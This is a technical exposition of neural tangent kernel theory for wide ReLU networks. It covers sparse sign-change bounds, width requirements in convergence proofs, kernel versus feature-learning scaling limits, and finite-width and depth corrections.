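When neurons switch, the operator for three weight matrices becomes W_3 (D_2 + D′_2) W_2 (D_1 + D′_1) W_1, which multiplies out into four terms. One contains no changes, two contain a change in one layer, and the fourth is W_3 D′_2 W_2 D′_1 W_1. There, D′_1 and D′_2 restrict W_2 to the connections from neurons that switched in layer 1 to neurons that switched in layer 2. Both sets of neurons are small, so the factor D′_2 W_2 D′_1 is small.

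Lemma 8.6 applies the same expansion to any number of layers. It assumes that at most s neurons switch in each layer, where

s ≤ O(m/(L³ log m)).

Under this sparsity condition, the sparse-to-sparse bound √(s log m/m) is at most 1/(100L^1.5). A term with j changed layers has two end pieces, each with norm bounded by a constant, and j − 1 middle pieces, each with norm at most 1/(100L^1.5). Each D′ contributes a factor of at most 3. A sign change has size 1, but the lemma allows 3 to leave room for later steps that compare two perturbed networks. For a product with 20 on/off matrices and end pieces set to 1, the terms add up as follows.

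| Changed layers | Number of terms | Total with the sparse bound | Total if each middle piece could stretch by √20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 190 | 0.19 | 7,600 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 0.0004 | 620,000 |

The sparse bound keeps the estimate from growing exponentially with depth. Each further changed layer multiplies the total by at most L, for the choice of layer, and by a factor of order 1/L^1.5, so the totals shrink as more layers change. Without the bound, they keep growing.

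Allen-Zhu and colleagues conclude that the perturbed operator still stretches a vector by at most order √L, but their argument as written proves only a bound of order L. The terms with one changed layer already add up to order L, as the first row of the table shows. The stronger bound may well hold, because contributions from different layers point in nearly unrelated directions and should add up like √L, but the proof does not use this. The error matters little, because it only enlarges terms that other terms dominate, and by at most a power of L.

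The sum converges if the middle pieces are of order 1/L, which is a weaker condition than the lemma assumes, so s could be as large as order m/(L² log m). The shorter induction by Li and colleagues has this same limit on s and bounds the altered operators by L√(log m).

The condition is still strict. For ten layers of a million neurons each, m/(L³ log m) is about 72, so apart from constants only 72 neurons per layer may switch for any one input. Substituting the forward lemma's count of mω^(2/3)L sign changes gives a limit on how far the weights can move, ω ≤ O(1/(L⁶ log^(3/2) m)). This is stricter than the forward lemma's limit once L exceeds log m, which is about 14 at this width.

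The weights also move, by at most ω in each layer. A second expansion, in the weight changes, accounts for this movement. Each weight change contributes a factor of ω and splits the operator into one more piece, with norm of order √L, so the sum converges when ω is below order 1/L^1.5.

### The backward signal changes more than the forward signal

Consider a network with one output, y = B h_L, where B is a row of m random weights with variance 1. Let p_ℓ be the row vector B D_L W_L … W_(ℓ+1) D_ℓ. Its k-th entry is the rate at which the output rises when the pre-activation of neuron k in layer ℓ rises. The gradient with respect to W_ℓ is the product of p_ℓ and the signal h_(ℓ−1) from the layer below. The tangent kernel at two inputs x and z is therefore

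K(x, z) = Σ_ℓ (p_ℓ(x)·p_ℓ(z)) × (h_(ℓ−1)(x)·h_(ℓ−1)(z)).

The kernel stays put if both the forward signals h and the backward signals p do. The forward lemma covers h. For p, Allen-Zhu and colleagues first show that at the starting weights its length is at most order √m, and that any s of its entries have a combined length of at most order √(s log m). In Lemma 8.7 they replace the starting on/off states and weights by the perturbed ones, one layer at a time. With s = mω^(2/3)L, the change in p_ℓ is at most order

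ω^(1/3) L² √(m log m).

The exponent is 1/3 because a vector with s entries of size about 1 has length about √s, and s scales as ω^(2/3), so √s scales as ω^(1/3). In the last layer, for example, p_L is B with a zero for every neuron that is off, so its length is about √(m/2), or 707 for a million neurons. If 10,000 neurons switch, 10,000 entries of size about 1 appear or disappear, and the change has length about 100, which is about 14 per cent of the length of p_L.

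At ω = 0.001, which allows about that many switches in the worst case, the forward signal in the first trained layer changes by only about 0.1 per cent. A neuron that has only just switched barely alters the forward signal, but it adds or removes its full output weight in the backward signal. If the perturbation were independent of the starting weights and switched only 280 neurons, the backward signal would change by about 2.4 per cent, still much more than the forward signal.

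### Why the gradient cannot vanish

For gradient descent to reach zero loss, the gradient must stay large while the loss is large. One example's gradient is easy to bound from below because it is the product of a backward and a forward signal of known lengths. But the gradients of n examples could cancel each other.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues rule this out using a technique from Li and Liang. Let φ be the smallest distance between two training inputs, F half the sum of squared errors, and i the example with the largest error. In the last trained layer, a fraction of the neurons of order φ/n have pre-activations within about φ/(10n√m) of zero on example i and farther from zero on all the other examples. This requires the signals of different examples to remain distinct, and a lemma shows that they stay at least about φ/2 apart in every layer, provided φ is below order 1/L.

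They then split the Gaussian weights of the last layer into a main part and a small independent part that points along the signal of example i. The small part turns each selected neuron on or off for example i with equal probability, and leaves its state on every other example unchanged. The other examples' contribution to the neuron's gradient is then a fixed vector, to which example i either adds its own contribution or adds nothing. These two outcomes differ by the whole contribution of example i, so at least one of them is at least half that long. Adding up the selected neurons gives

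‖∇F‖² ≥ order (φm/n²) × F.

The neurons closest to switching, which cause all the difficulty in the stability proof, supply this lower bound.

The errors change during training and depend on the random weights, so the proof uses a grid over the possible vectors of n errors to extend the bound to all of them. Backward stability then extends the bound from the starting weights to the rest of the ball. As a fraction of the lower bound, the squared gradient changes by at most order n³ω^(2/3)L⁴ log m / φ, so the bound still holds if ω is below order φ^(3/2)/(n^(9/2)L⁶), up to logarithmic factors. For 100 examples at distance 0.1 and five layers, that is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Inside this ball the network has no saddle points and no local minima with positive loss.

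### A descent inequality for a function with kinks

A large gradient guarantees progress only if the loss does not bend too sharply along the step. For a smooth function, a step W′ changes the loss by the gradient term plus at most a multiple of ‖W′‖², so a small enough step always lowers it. The ReLU network does not have this property, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove a weaker one that they call semi-smoothness. For a network with one output, and with all norms of W′ meaning the largest spectral norm over the layers,

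F(W + W′) ≤ F(W) + ⟨∇F(W), W′⟩ + C√(nF(W)) ω^(1/3)L²√(m log m) ‖W′‖ + C nL²m ‖W′‖².

The third term on the right comes from the kinks in the activation function. It is proportional to ‖W′‖ rather than ‖W′‖², so smaller steps do not make it negligible next to the gradient term. Only a smaller ω does, because the term measures how much the backward signals can differ within the ball.

Ordinary training often leaves the ball. Allen-Zhu and colleagues plotted the loss around the path of stochastic gradient descent for VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, on the CIFAR-10 images, at six stages between epochs 5 and 160. The gradient remained large, and following it lowered the loss. The plots cover only two directions at each stage, the gradient and the direction of most negative curvature. The results suggest that descent works far outside the region where the theorem guarantees it, but they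 do not test whether the network stays close to its linearised model.

### Where the width n²⁴ comes from

The convergence theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues requires a width of order n²⁴L¹²/φ⁸, up to logarithmic factors, for a network with one output. The exponent 24 follows from the bounds above in a few lines.

A gradient step of size η lowers the loss by about η‖∇F‖², which is at least order ηφmF/n². In each layer the gradient is at most order √(nmF), so the kink term adds at most order η n m L² ω^(1/3) F. The step makes progress if the kink term is the smaller of the two, and therefore if

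ω^(1/3) ≤ order φ/(n³L²).

Cubing gives ω ≤ order φ³/(n⁹L⁶). The proof bounds the total movement by the number of steps times the largest possible step, which gives order n³/(φ√m). For the movement to fit inside the ball, √m must be at least order n¹²L⁶/φ⁴, so the width m must be at least order n²⁴L¹²/φ⁸. The cube comes from the exponent 1/3 in the backward bound, so the worst-case count of sign changes accounts for most of the power of n.

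Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, reduce the width to order n⁸L¹²/φ⁴ and the number of steps from order n⁶L²/φ² to n²L²/φ. These orders omit the dependence on the target loss. They attribute the gain to a better lower bound on the gradient and a sharper estimate of the path length. Both effects can be traced in the calculation above. If the lower bound on ‖∇F‖² improves by a factor of n, to order φmF/n, the kink term is harmless for ω^(1/3) up to order √φ/(nL²).

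Measuring the path against the fall in √F also gives a tighter bound on its length. A small gradient step moves the weights by η‖∇F‖ and lowers √F by about η‖∇F‖²/(2√F), so the distance per unit of decrease is about 2√F/‖∇F‖, which is at most of order √(n/(φm)). Since √F starts at about √n, the total distance is at most of order n/√(φm). Combining this with the new limit on ω gives a required width of exactly n⁸L¹²/φ⁴.

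| For n = 100 and φ = 0.1, leaving out L, constants and logarithms | Width | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | 10⁵⁶ | 10¹⁴ |
| Zou and Gu | 10²⁰ | 10⁵ |

The factor L¹² is the same in both. With stochastic gradient descent and batches of size B, Zou and Gu need a much larger width, n¹⁷L¹²/(B⁴φ⁸). For two-layer networks, the width in their gradient descent result becomes n⁸/φ⁴. Munteanu and colleagues need less with their paired start. Their width is n²/λ0², and λ0 is at least order φ/n² for such data, so the width is at most order n⁶/φ².

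The tables in *An Improved Analysis* also list a theorem by Simon Du and co-workers for deep networks with smooth activations. It requires width 2^(O(L))n⁴/λ⁴, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a kernel matrix defined layer by layer. This width grows exponentially with depth. The sparse bounds for ReLU networks avoid that growth, but they require a higher power of n.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues extend their theorem to simple convolutional and residual networks and to other losses, including cross-entropy. For convolutional networks, the argument for counting neurons that start close to switching sign has to change, because each position in the image receives input from only a few positions in the layer below and the weight matrix is mostly zeros. They add a small random bias to every neuron and use its randomness to bound this count.

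### How close the network is to its linearised model

The same estimates bound the gap between the network and its linearised model. Freeze the on/off states at their starting values, and the only error comes from the neurons that have switched. In each layer, the current pre-activations of those neurons form a vector of length at most order ωL^(3/2). The part of the backward signal that multiplies them has length at most order √(s log m), where s = mω^(2/3)L. Multiplying these and adding up L layers gives the output error,

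O(L³ ω^(4/3) √(m log m)).

The remaining error comes from weight changes interacting across layers and is smaller. The gradient at any point in the ball differs from the starting gradient by a relative amount of at most order ω^(1/3)L³√(log m). The same bound holds for the tangent kernel when ω is below order 1/(L⁹ log^(3/2) m).

Training moves the weights a distance ω of order 1/√m, so the output error is of order m^(−2/3) × m^(1/2) = m^(−1/6), ignoring depth and logarithmic factors.

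| Width | m^(−1/6) |
|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.1 |
| 10¹² | 0.01 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.001 |

The error bound is ω^(4/3)√m, where m is the width and ω is how far the weights move from their starting values. If ω shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, making the bound ten times smaller takes a million times the width. The bound stays below 1 for ω up to m^(−3/8). Weights that move this far can change the output by about ω√m = m^(1/8), which is only 5.6 for a width of one million.

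Guaranteeing closeness to the linearised model takes a wider network than guaranteeing convergence, even within one proof. At the smallest width in the convergence theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues, ω^(1/3) is about φ/(n³L²) and ω√m is about n³/φ. Their product times L³ is L, so the bound allows the network's output to differ from the linearised model's by order L, up to logarithms, while the targets are of order 1. Gradient descent provably reaches zero loss at this width, but the theorem does not show that it finds the same function as the linearised model. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take at least a million times more neurons.

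The bound on the kernel is probably loose as well. In a two-layer network with fixed output weights of ±1, a kernel entry changes by at most the share of neurons that switch on either input, which is of order ω^(2/3). The proof for deep networks uses the length of the gradient and gets the square root of that share. In the two-layer case, counting the switched neurons directly gives a change of order m^(−1/3) instead of m^(−1/6). It is less clear that the same improvement is possible for lower layers of a deep network, because a switch in one layer changes the backward signal at every neuron below it.

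### Networks in which few neurons are on

With an ordinary ReLU, about half of the neurons are on for any input, and only the sign changes are sparse. Raising the threshold with a shifted ReLU, max(z − b, 0), makes the activations sparse too, because a neuron is on only when its inner product z with the input exceeds b.

Song, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *Does Preprocessing Help Training Over-parameterized Neural Networks?*, use this to reduce the computation needed for training. They take the two-layer network of Du and colleagues and give every neuron the same threshold b, which stays fixed during training. Each step of ordinary gradient descent computes m inner products of length d for each of n inputs, which takes on the order of mnd operations. If few neurons are active, the computer can skip the others, provided it can find the active ones without checking them all.

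They find the active neurons with half-space reporting, a geometric search structure that returns every point on one side of a plane. One version of their algorithm stores the weight vectors and updates the structure as the neurons move, which takes time of order m^(1−Θ(1/d))nd per step. The other stores the fixed training inputs and takes about m^(4/5)nd time per step with b = √(0.4 log m). Building the second structure takes about n^d time, so it suits only inputs of low dimension. They avoid faster approximate searches because these can miss active neurons, which would invalidate the convergence proof.

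The share of neurons that are on at the start is at most e^(−b²/2). For m = 1,000,000 neurons and b = √(0.4 log m), which is about 2.35, this bound gives about 63,000 active neurons, while the exact Gaussian probability gives about 9,400. Neurons that are off at the start may switch on during training. Song and colleagues bound their number as in the unshifted case, by counting the neurons that start within R of the threshold, and conclude that the number of active neurons stays of order me^(−b²/2).

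### What the threshold costs

These savings are for a fixed width, but the width that the proof requires grows with b. Song and colleagues need a width of order n⁴b²/λ_b⁴, up to logarithms, where λ_b is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix with threshold b. If every input is at least φ away from every other input and from its negative, they prove that

e^(−b²/2) φ/(100n²) ≤ λ_b ≤ e^(−b²/2).

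Substituting the lower bound gives a width of order e^(2b²)b²n¹²/φ⁴. (The paper prints n¹⁰, but (n²)⁴ · n⁴ = n¹².) With b² = 0.4 log m, the factor e^(2b²) equals m^0.8, so m^0.2 must exceed about n¹²/φ⁴, and the width must be at least n⁶⁰/φ²⁰. For n = 100 and φ = 0.1, that is 10¹⁴⁰ neurons, of which up to 10¹¹² are active. At b = 0 the same theorem requires 10²⁸ neurons in total. Judged by the widths the proof requires, raising the threshold makes each training step take more computation.

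These are upper bounds on the width, so a real network with a raised threshold may train at a modest width. But the theorem does not prove an overall saving.

The case b = 2 shows how the threshold affects the counting argument.

| | b = 0 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of neurons that are on | 50% | 2.3% |
| Share within R of switching | 0.80R | 0.11R |
| Neurons within R of switching per active neuron | 1.6R | 4.7R |
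| λ_b for mutually orthogonal inputs | 0.5 | 0.023 |
| λ_b for two inputs 0.1 radian apart | 0.018 | 0.0023 |

Raising b from 0 to 2 reduces the number of neurons that can switch by a factor of about 7. But it reduces the share of active neurons, which equals the kernel's diagonal entries, by a factor of 22. The ratio of neurons close to switching to active neurons is therefore three times as high as at b = 0, and for large b it grows like 2bR.

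The change in the smallest eigenvalue λ_b depends on both the ratio and how much the active sets of different inputs overlap. For orthogonal inputs the kernel matrix is diagonal, so λ_b falls by the full factor of 22. A proof that allows the kernel to change by a fixed fraction of λ_b must then reduce the permitted movement R to about a third. For two nearly parallel inputs, λ_b depends mostly on the neurons that are on for one input and off for the other. These neurons also lie close to the threshold, so λ_b falls by a factor of 8, about as much as the share of neurons that can switch, and R hardly changes. The raised threshold does not let the neurons move further in either case.

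Part of the large width requirement comes from a loose bound in the proof. Song and colleagues bound the share of neurons that can switch by the smaller of R and a multiple of e^(−b²/2). For R ≤ 1/b, the two factors multiply, so the share is at most about 2.2R e^(−b²/2). With this tighter bound, the permitted R no longer shrinks as b grows, and the factor e^(2b²) in the width falls to e^(b²). The guaranteed number of active neurons, which is at most the width times e^(−b²/2), would still grow like e^(b²/2).

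## Theorems on when the kernel moves and what a fixed kernel cannot learn

The neurons of a wide two-layer network can stay near their starting weights because the sum over neurons is multiplied by 1/√m. If we choose 1/m instead, the output is an average over neurons, which can change by a fixed amount only if typical neurons also change by a fixed amount.

### Two output factors

The network is f(x) = s Σ_r a_r max(w_r·x, 0), with starting weights of variance 1 and output weights fixed at ±1. For one training input of length 1, the error e is the target minus the output. A gradient step of size η changes the pre-activation of each active neuron by ηs a_r e and leaves the others unchanged. About half of the m neurons are active, so the output changes by about ηs²(m/2)e. Removing a fixed share of the error in one step therefore requires η of order 1/(s²m).

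With s = 1/√m, that means a step size of order 1, and each neuron moves by order 1/√m. With s = 1/m, it means a step size of order m, and each neuron moves by order 1. The table gives the result of one step with e = 1, using η = 1 for s = 1/√m and η = m for s = 1/m.

| Width | Movement, factor 1/√m | Share of neurons switching off | Movement, factor 1/m | Share of neurons switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
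| 100 | 0.1 | 2% | 1 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.2% | 1 | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.02% | 1 | 17% |

The linearised model predicts that the step raises the output by 0.5 in every row. With the factor 1/√m the real network misses this by only about 0.1/√m. With the factor 1/m its output rises by 0.41, however wide it is, because a sixth of the neurons have switched off on the way. (Relative to the 1/√m network, this is the output scale α = 1/√m.)

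With the 1/m factor, the output depends only on the distribution of the neurons' weights. In this setting, called the mean-field limit, a partial differential equation describes how training moves that distribution. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022) remark in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* that the mean-field results give no explicit convergence rates and need unrealistically large widths.

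### Kernel limits and feature-learning limits

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classify the ways to scale the weights and step size with the width m in fully connected networks of any depth. The weight matrix of layer l is m^(−a_l) times a trainable matrix whose entries start with standard deviation m^(−b_l), and the step size is ηm^(−c). They keep only the choices of exponents that are stable (signals and outputs stay bounded as the width grows) and non-trivial (the output changes during training).

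Every such choice then has an infinite-width limit of exactly one of two kinds. In a feature-learning limit, some training run changes each activation in the last hidden layer by an amount that does not shrink as the width m grows. In a kernel limit, the network's function follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel. If the change in each of those activations is of order m^(−r), the limit is feature-learning when r = 0 and kernel when r > 0. The NTK scaling has r = 1/2. The standard scaling in training software also has r = 1/2 once the step size shrinks like 1/m, as it must to keep the outputs from diverging.

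The reason is mostly the size of the output weights. If they start at size m^(−q) and each hidden activation changes by about m^(−r), the output changes by about m × m^(−q) × m^(−r), because gradient descent moves each activation in the direction that reduces the loss through its output weight, so the contributions add up. This stays bounded only if q + r ≥ 1. Ordinary output weights have q = 1/2, which forces r ≥ 1/2. Activations can change by a fixed amount (r = 0) only if the output weights start at 1/m or smaller, and then the starting output is a sum of m random terms that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m. Yang and Hu prove that the starting output is zero in every feature-learning limit. If r > 0, the changes in the activations vanish as m grows, and a first-order expansion becomes exact in the limit.

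In the rigorous proof, Yang and Hu write the whole training run as a sequence of matrix multiplications and entrywise functions. At large width, the entries of each activation vector behave like independent draws from one distribution, which they compute step by step.

Their maximal-update parametrisation (μP) lets every weight matrix move as much as possible without making the outputs diverge. Below, "effective step size" means the step size for the weight matrix itself.

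| Scaling | Starting weights: input, hidden, output layer | Effective step size: input, hidden, output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, small step | 1, 1/√m, 1/√m | η/m, η/m, η/m |
| NTK | 1, 1/√m, 1/√m | η, η/m, η/m |
| Maximal-update | 1, 1/√m, 1/m | ηm, η, η/m |

With one hidden layer, μP is the mean-field scaling. With more layers, μP keeps the hidden weights at their usual size. If the hidden weights also start at size 1/m, the function stays at its starting value. Yang and Hu note this problem in some earlier deep mean-field proposals. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) describes a case in which such a network does learn. The signals above the first layer vanish at the start, but every layer learns features after one gradient step.

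Yang and Hu prove that pretraining in a kernel limit is no better than a random start, even if the second task retrains the whole network. If the second task trains just a new output layer on frozen activations, the result depends on those activations only through their inner products, which pretraining doesn't change in a kernel limit. They also computed the kernel and feature-learning limits for Word2Vec, which learns word vectors from text. The kernel limit's vectors were essentially random. The feature-learning limit beat both the kernel limit and finite networks, and the finite networks approached the feature-learning limit as their width grew.

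The classification applies only in the infinite-width limit, so a finite network with standard scaling can still learn features. It assumes tanh or a smoothed ReLU, though Yang and Hu expect it to hold more widely. It also assumes a fixed number of training steps as the width grows, and it does not guarantee a low training loss. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the either-or result to adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

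### How fast the kernel changes at finite width

*Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy* (Huang and Yau, 2019) shows how much the kernel of a finite network in the NTK scaling moves when the activation is smooth. The outputs change at a rate set by the kernel K₂ and the errors. K₂ changes at a rate set by the errors and K₃, an object that takes three inputs. K₃ changes at a rate set by K₄, and so on without end.

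They prove that, up to logarithms, K₃ starts at order 1/m and K₄ stays at order 1/m. At time t, K₃ and the kernel's rate of change are therefore at most of order (1 + t)/m. Earlier proofs bounded the kernel's total change by order 1/√m, although experiments had suggested 1/m.

This gives a width sufficient for convergence. By time t each kernel entry has changed by at most about t²/m, so the n-by-n matrix has changed by at most about nt²/m in spectral norm. Because Huang and Yau average the loss over n examples, training takes time of about n/λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the starting kernel matrix. The change therefore stays below λ if m exceeds order n³/λ³, which matches their result up to logarithmic factors. They treat the depth as constant, and they assume that the activation has many bounded derivatives and that every small group of training inputs is linearly independent.

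Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, derive the 1/m rate with a counting rule. The kernel's average rate of change is the average of a product of the output and its derivatives. In the diagram for this product, each factor is a point, and two points are joined if they share a summed weight index. With k factors, E connected groups of even size and O of odd size, the average is at most of order m^(E + O/2 − k/2). The kernel's rate of change has four factors in two odd groups, so the exponent is 0 + 1 − 2 = −1. For networks with three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192, they measured exponents of −0.98 for linear activations, −1.03 for ReLU and −1.01 for tanh.

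The rule is a conjecture in general, but Dyer and Gur-Ari prove it for linear networks, for smooth networks with one hidden layer, and for ReLU networks when all the inputs are equal. To get from the kernel's derivatives at the start of training to the kernel at a later time, they assume that the kernel is analytic in time and that the time expansion can be exchanged with the large-width limit.

That last step looks unsafe for the ReLU, because derivatives at the starting weights do not capture sign changes. In the two-layer example above, one step with the factor 1/√m switches off about a fraction 0.2/√m of the neurons and switches none on, so the kernel entry falls by about 0.2/√m even though its derivative is zero.

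| Result | Order of the kernel's change | At m = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ReLU network, worst case over the ball (Allen-Zhu and colleagues) | m^(−1/6) | 0.1 |
| Two-layer ReLU network, upper bound from each neuron's movement (Du and colleagues) | m^(−1/2) | 0.001 |
| Two-layer ReLU example, one step | m^(−1/2) | 0.001 |
| Smooth activations (Huang and Yau) | m^(−1) | 0.000001 |

So for two layers, the proof by Du and colleagues gives the right power of m. In deep ReLU networks, ordinary training probably changes the kernel by an amount closer to 1/√m than to the worst-case m^(−1/6), but that is an extrapolation from a small example.

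### Depth against width

All these rates are for fixed depth. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, let the number of layers L grow with the width in ReLU networks. At initialization, the average of the kernel entry K(x, x) is L(1/2 + ‖x‖²/d) at any width, where d is the input dimension. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, prove more generally that the diagonal of the kernel matrix has no finite-width corrections for activations like the ReLU. Their first-order corrections for arbitrary inputs match sampled networks at widths of about 20 and above.

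The spread around the average does depend on the width. A ReLU layer of width m multiplies the squared length of its input by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/m. The product of these factors over L layers has second moment (1 + 5/m)^L, which is about e^(5L/m). Hanin and Nica show that the average of K(x, x)² divided by the square of the average of K(x, x) grows at this rate, up to constant factors. If depth and width grow together, the kernel stays random even as both go to infinity.

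Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, find the exact limit of that ratio. For weights of variance 2/m and an input dimension much smaller than the width, their formula gives the following.

| Depth ÷ width | Standard deviation of K(x, x) ÷ its average |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 7.4 |

The kernel of a network with 10 layers of 1,000 neurons varies by about a fifth from one random start to the next.

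Hanin and Nica also bound the kernel's average change in the first gradient step on a single example. Relative to the kernel and per unit of step size, the change is of order (L²/(md)) e^(5L/m). This falls like 1/m at fixed depth but doesn't vanish if depth, width and input dimension grow together. Their theorem uses the derivative at the starting weights, so it too leaves out sign changes. They note from earlier work that such networks train unstably unless L/m is small, and conjecture that for small but non-zero L/m a network can both train and learn some features.

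The variance of the starting weights also affects whether the kernel moves. Seleznova and Kutyniok consider weights of variance σ²/m. When σ² is above 2, gradients grow with depth, the kernel is random, and its relative change in the first step becomes infinite in the limit of large depth and width. When σ² is below 2, gradients shrink with depth, and in the same limit the kernel becomes deterministic and does not change in the first step.

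The formulas show that the kernel hardly distinguishes inputs in that last case, even though the case seems to favor the fixed-kernel picture. With σ² = 1, each layer contributes half as much to the kernel as the layer after it, and the kernel comes almost entirely from the biases of the last few layers. The kernel entry for two different inputs then approaches the entry for one input with itself. Even in this case, the kernel changed over a longer run when Seleznova and Kutyniok trained networks on handwritten digits.

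*Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) concludes that the infinite-depth limit of the infinitely wide kernel is trivial and cannot explain how well deep networks perform. In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) reply that this result depends on how one takes the limit. If the depth grows slowly enough with the size of the data set and training stops at a suitable time, an infinitely wide ReLU network keeps a well-behaved, non-trivial output.

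A narrow network can also have a fixed kernel if it is deep enough. *Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis of Deep Narrow Neural Networks* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2022) studies ReLU networks in which each layer has one more neuron than the total number of inputs and outputs. For images of 784 pixels and 10 outputs, that is 795 neurons, regardless of the number of examples. The starting weights copy the input unchanged from layer to layer, and the extra neuron in each layer computes a random ReLU function of it. Over L layers, these extra neurons act like one wide layer. As L grows, the suitably scaled kernel converges to a fixed limit and stays there during training. The construction needs inputs with positive entries and very large starting biases, and deep narrow networks with ordinary starting weights do not train.

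### One neuron that fixed features cannot approximate

A network whose kernel stays fixed can learn only what a linear model on random features can. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, prove that such a model can fail to learn a single ReLU neuron.

The inputs x are standard Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, and the target is max(w*·x + b*, 0). The learner is a sum Σ_i u_i f_i(x) of N functions drawn at random without reference to the target, and training sets only the coefficients u_i. The linearised two-layer ReLU network has this form. Its features are the coordinates of x multiplied by the frozen on/off states. Yehudai and Shamir show that there is a weight vector w* of length d³ and a bias b* of size at most 6d⁴ + 1 such that, with high probability, a mean squared error of 1/50 or less requires

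N × max|u_i| ≥ e^(cd)/(200d⁴)

for some constant c > 0. Either the number of features or the size of the coefficients must grow exponentially with the dimension. If the features depend on x only through a random first layer, as the neurons of an untrained network do, the result holds for every w* of that length.

The proof builds a zigzag wave ψ out of about 6d² ReLU neurons that share one direction and differ in their biases. When ‖w‖ = d, ψ(w·x) goes up and down many times over the range of the data. Waves in different random directions are almost uncorrelated, so no fixed function can correlate with more than a few of them. The squared correlation of ψ(w·x) with any fixed function f, averaged over the direction of w, is at most 20‖f‖²e^(−c′d), where c′ is another constant.

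A sum of N random features with modest coefficients therefore has almost no correlation with the wave, whose mean square is at least 1/6, and can't approximate it. But if the features could approximate every neuron in the wave, adding up the approximations would approximate the wave. So at least one of its neurons is out of reach. (Adding up the errors with the triangle inequality gives a threshold nearer 1/1,000 than the printed 1/50. Only a constant is at stake.)

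In contrast, gradient-based methods can efficiently learn a single ReLU neuron on Gaussian inputs. However, those results usually leave out the bias, and the neuron that is hard for a fixed kernel may need one. Yehudai and Shamir believe that this is not a real obstacle.

The precision matters more. With zero bias, a neuron with weights of length d³ has a mean square of d⁶/2, so an error of 1/50 is 1/(25d⁶) of that. The theorem doesn't rule out a rough fit by a fixed kernel.

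### Fewer samples after one large step

Other separations concern the number of training examples needed. Damian and colleagues cite a lower bound from Ghorbani and co-workers, which shows that kernels need on the order of d^p examples to learn a polynomial of degree p in d dimensions, even if the polynomial depends on only a few directions. Damian and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network needs only about d²k + dk^p examples when the polynomial depends on k directions. For d = 100, k = 2 and p = 4, leaving out constants and logarithms, that is about 22,000 examples instead of 100 million.

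Their algorithm takes one very large gradient step on the hidden weights, with weight decay (a pull towards zero) set to the reciprocal of the step size. The decay exactly cancels the starting weights, leaving only the gradient multiplied by the step size, so the weights end up far outside a small ball around initialisation.

The algorithm first subtracts the best linear fit from the targets. For Gaussian inputs, the leading term in each neuron's gradient is then the target's average Hessian multiplied by that neuron's starting weights. The average Hessian maps every vector into the space spanned by the k relevant directions, so after the gradient step all the neurons' weights lie roughly in that space. The algorithm then draws new random biases and trains only the output layer. Learning a second polynomial of the same degree in the same directions takes only about k^p new examples, regardless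 of d.

The result assumes that the average Hessian reveals all k directions. This fails for some polynomials that depend on a single direction, and Damian and colleagues show that learners given only noisy averages over the data then need about d^(p/2) examples. They describe the extension of this bound to gradient descent as heuristic. Ordinary training also continues beyond one step on one layer.

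Allen-Zhu and Li proved a related gap for three-layer residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input. On certain simple functions, such a network reaches a much smaller test error than any kernel method given the same number of examples.

Each separation is proved for a family of targets chosen to be hard for fixed features, so none of them implies that a fixed kernel does badly on an arbitrary task. Yehudai and Shamir also prove that wide networks in the random-feature regime learn polynomials, though the required width grows very quickly with the degree. Comparing kernels with trained networks on images requires experiments.

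### Does the lazy regime have features?

St-Arnaud and colleagues dispute the usual conclusion that a network in the lazy regime learns no features, and they consider the division into lazy and feature-learning regimes too simple. Jacot and colleagues had pointed out that each hidden neuron's change vanishes as the width grows but the combined change does not, and St-Arnaud and colleagues confirm this in experiments on wide ReLU networks. They also prove that the inner products between the last-layer activations of different inputs vary during training.

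The two-layer network shows how this fits with Yang and Hu. Under the factor 1/√m, the vector of activation changes has length of order 1, and the inner product of two inputs' activation vectors also changes by order 1. But the inner product itself is of order m. At width 10,000, the activation vector of an input of length 1 has an inner product of about 5,000 with itself, so the relative change is a few parts in ten thousand.

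St-Arnaud and colleagues are right that the hidden layer moves and that this movement is what fits the training data. Yang and Hu divide by m, and on that measure the movement vanishes in the limit. Their measure is the relevant one for whether a second task can reuse what the hidden layer has learned, because a new output layer receives the activations on that scale. The disagreement is mostly over which quantity to call a "feature".

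### Bounds that use the trained kernel

Generalisation theorems need not evaluate the kernel at the start of training. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) bounds the gap between training and test error using the gradients at the trained weights. The bound applies to least-squares regression with fixed inputs, noisy targets and a penalty on the size of the weights.

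The effective dimension is defined as tr((H⁻¹G)²), where G is the average outer product of the trained network's gradients with themselves and H is the Hessian of the penalised training loss. If the training loss stays bounded, the expected generalization gap with n training examples is at most of order √(D/n), where D is the average effective dimension. For a linear model, this reduces to the classical bound for a fixed kernel. If a network's gradients collapse onto a few patterns during training, D can be far smaller than n.

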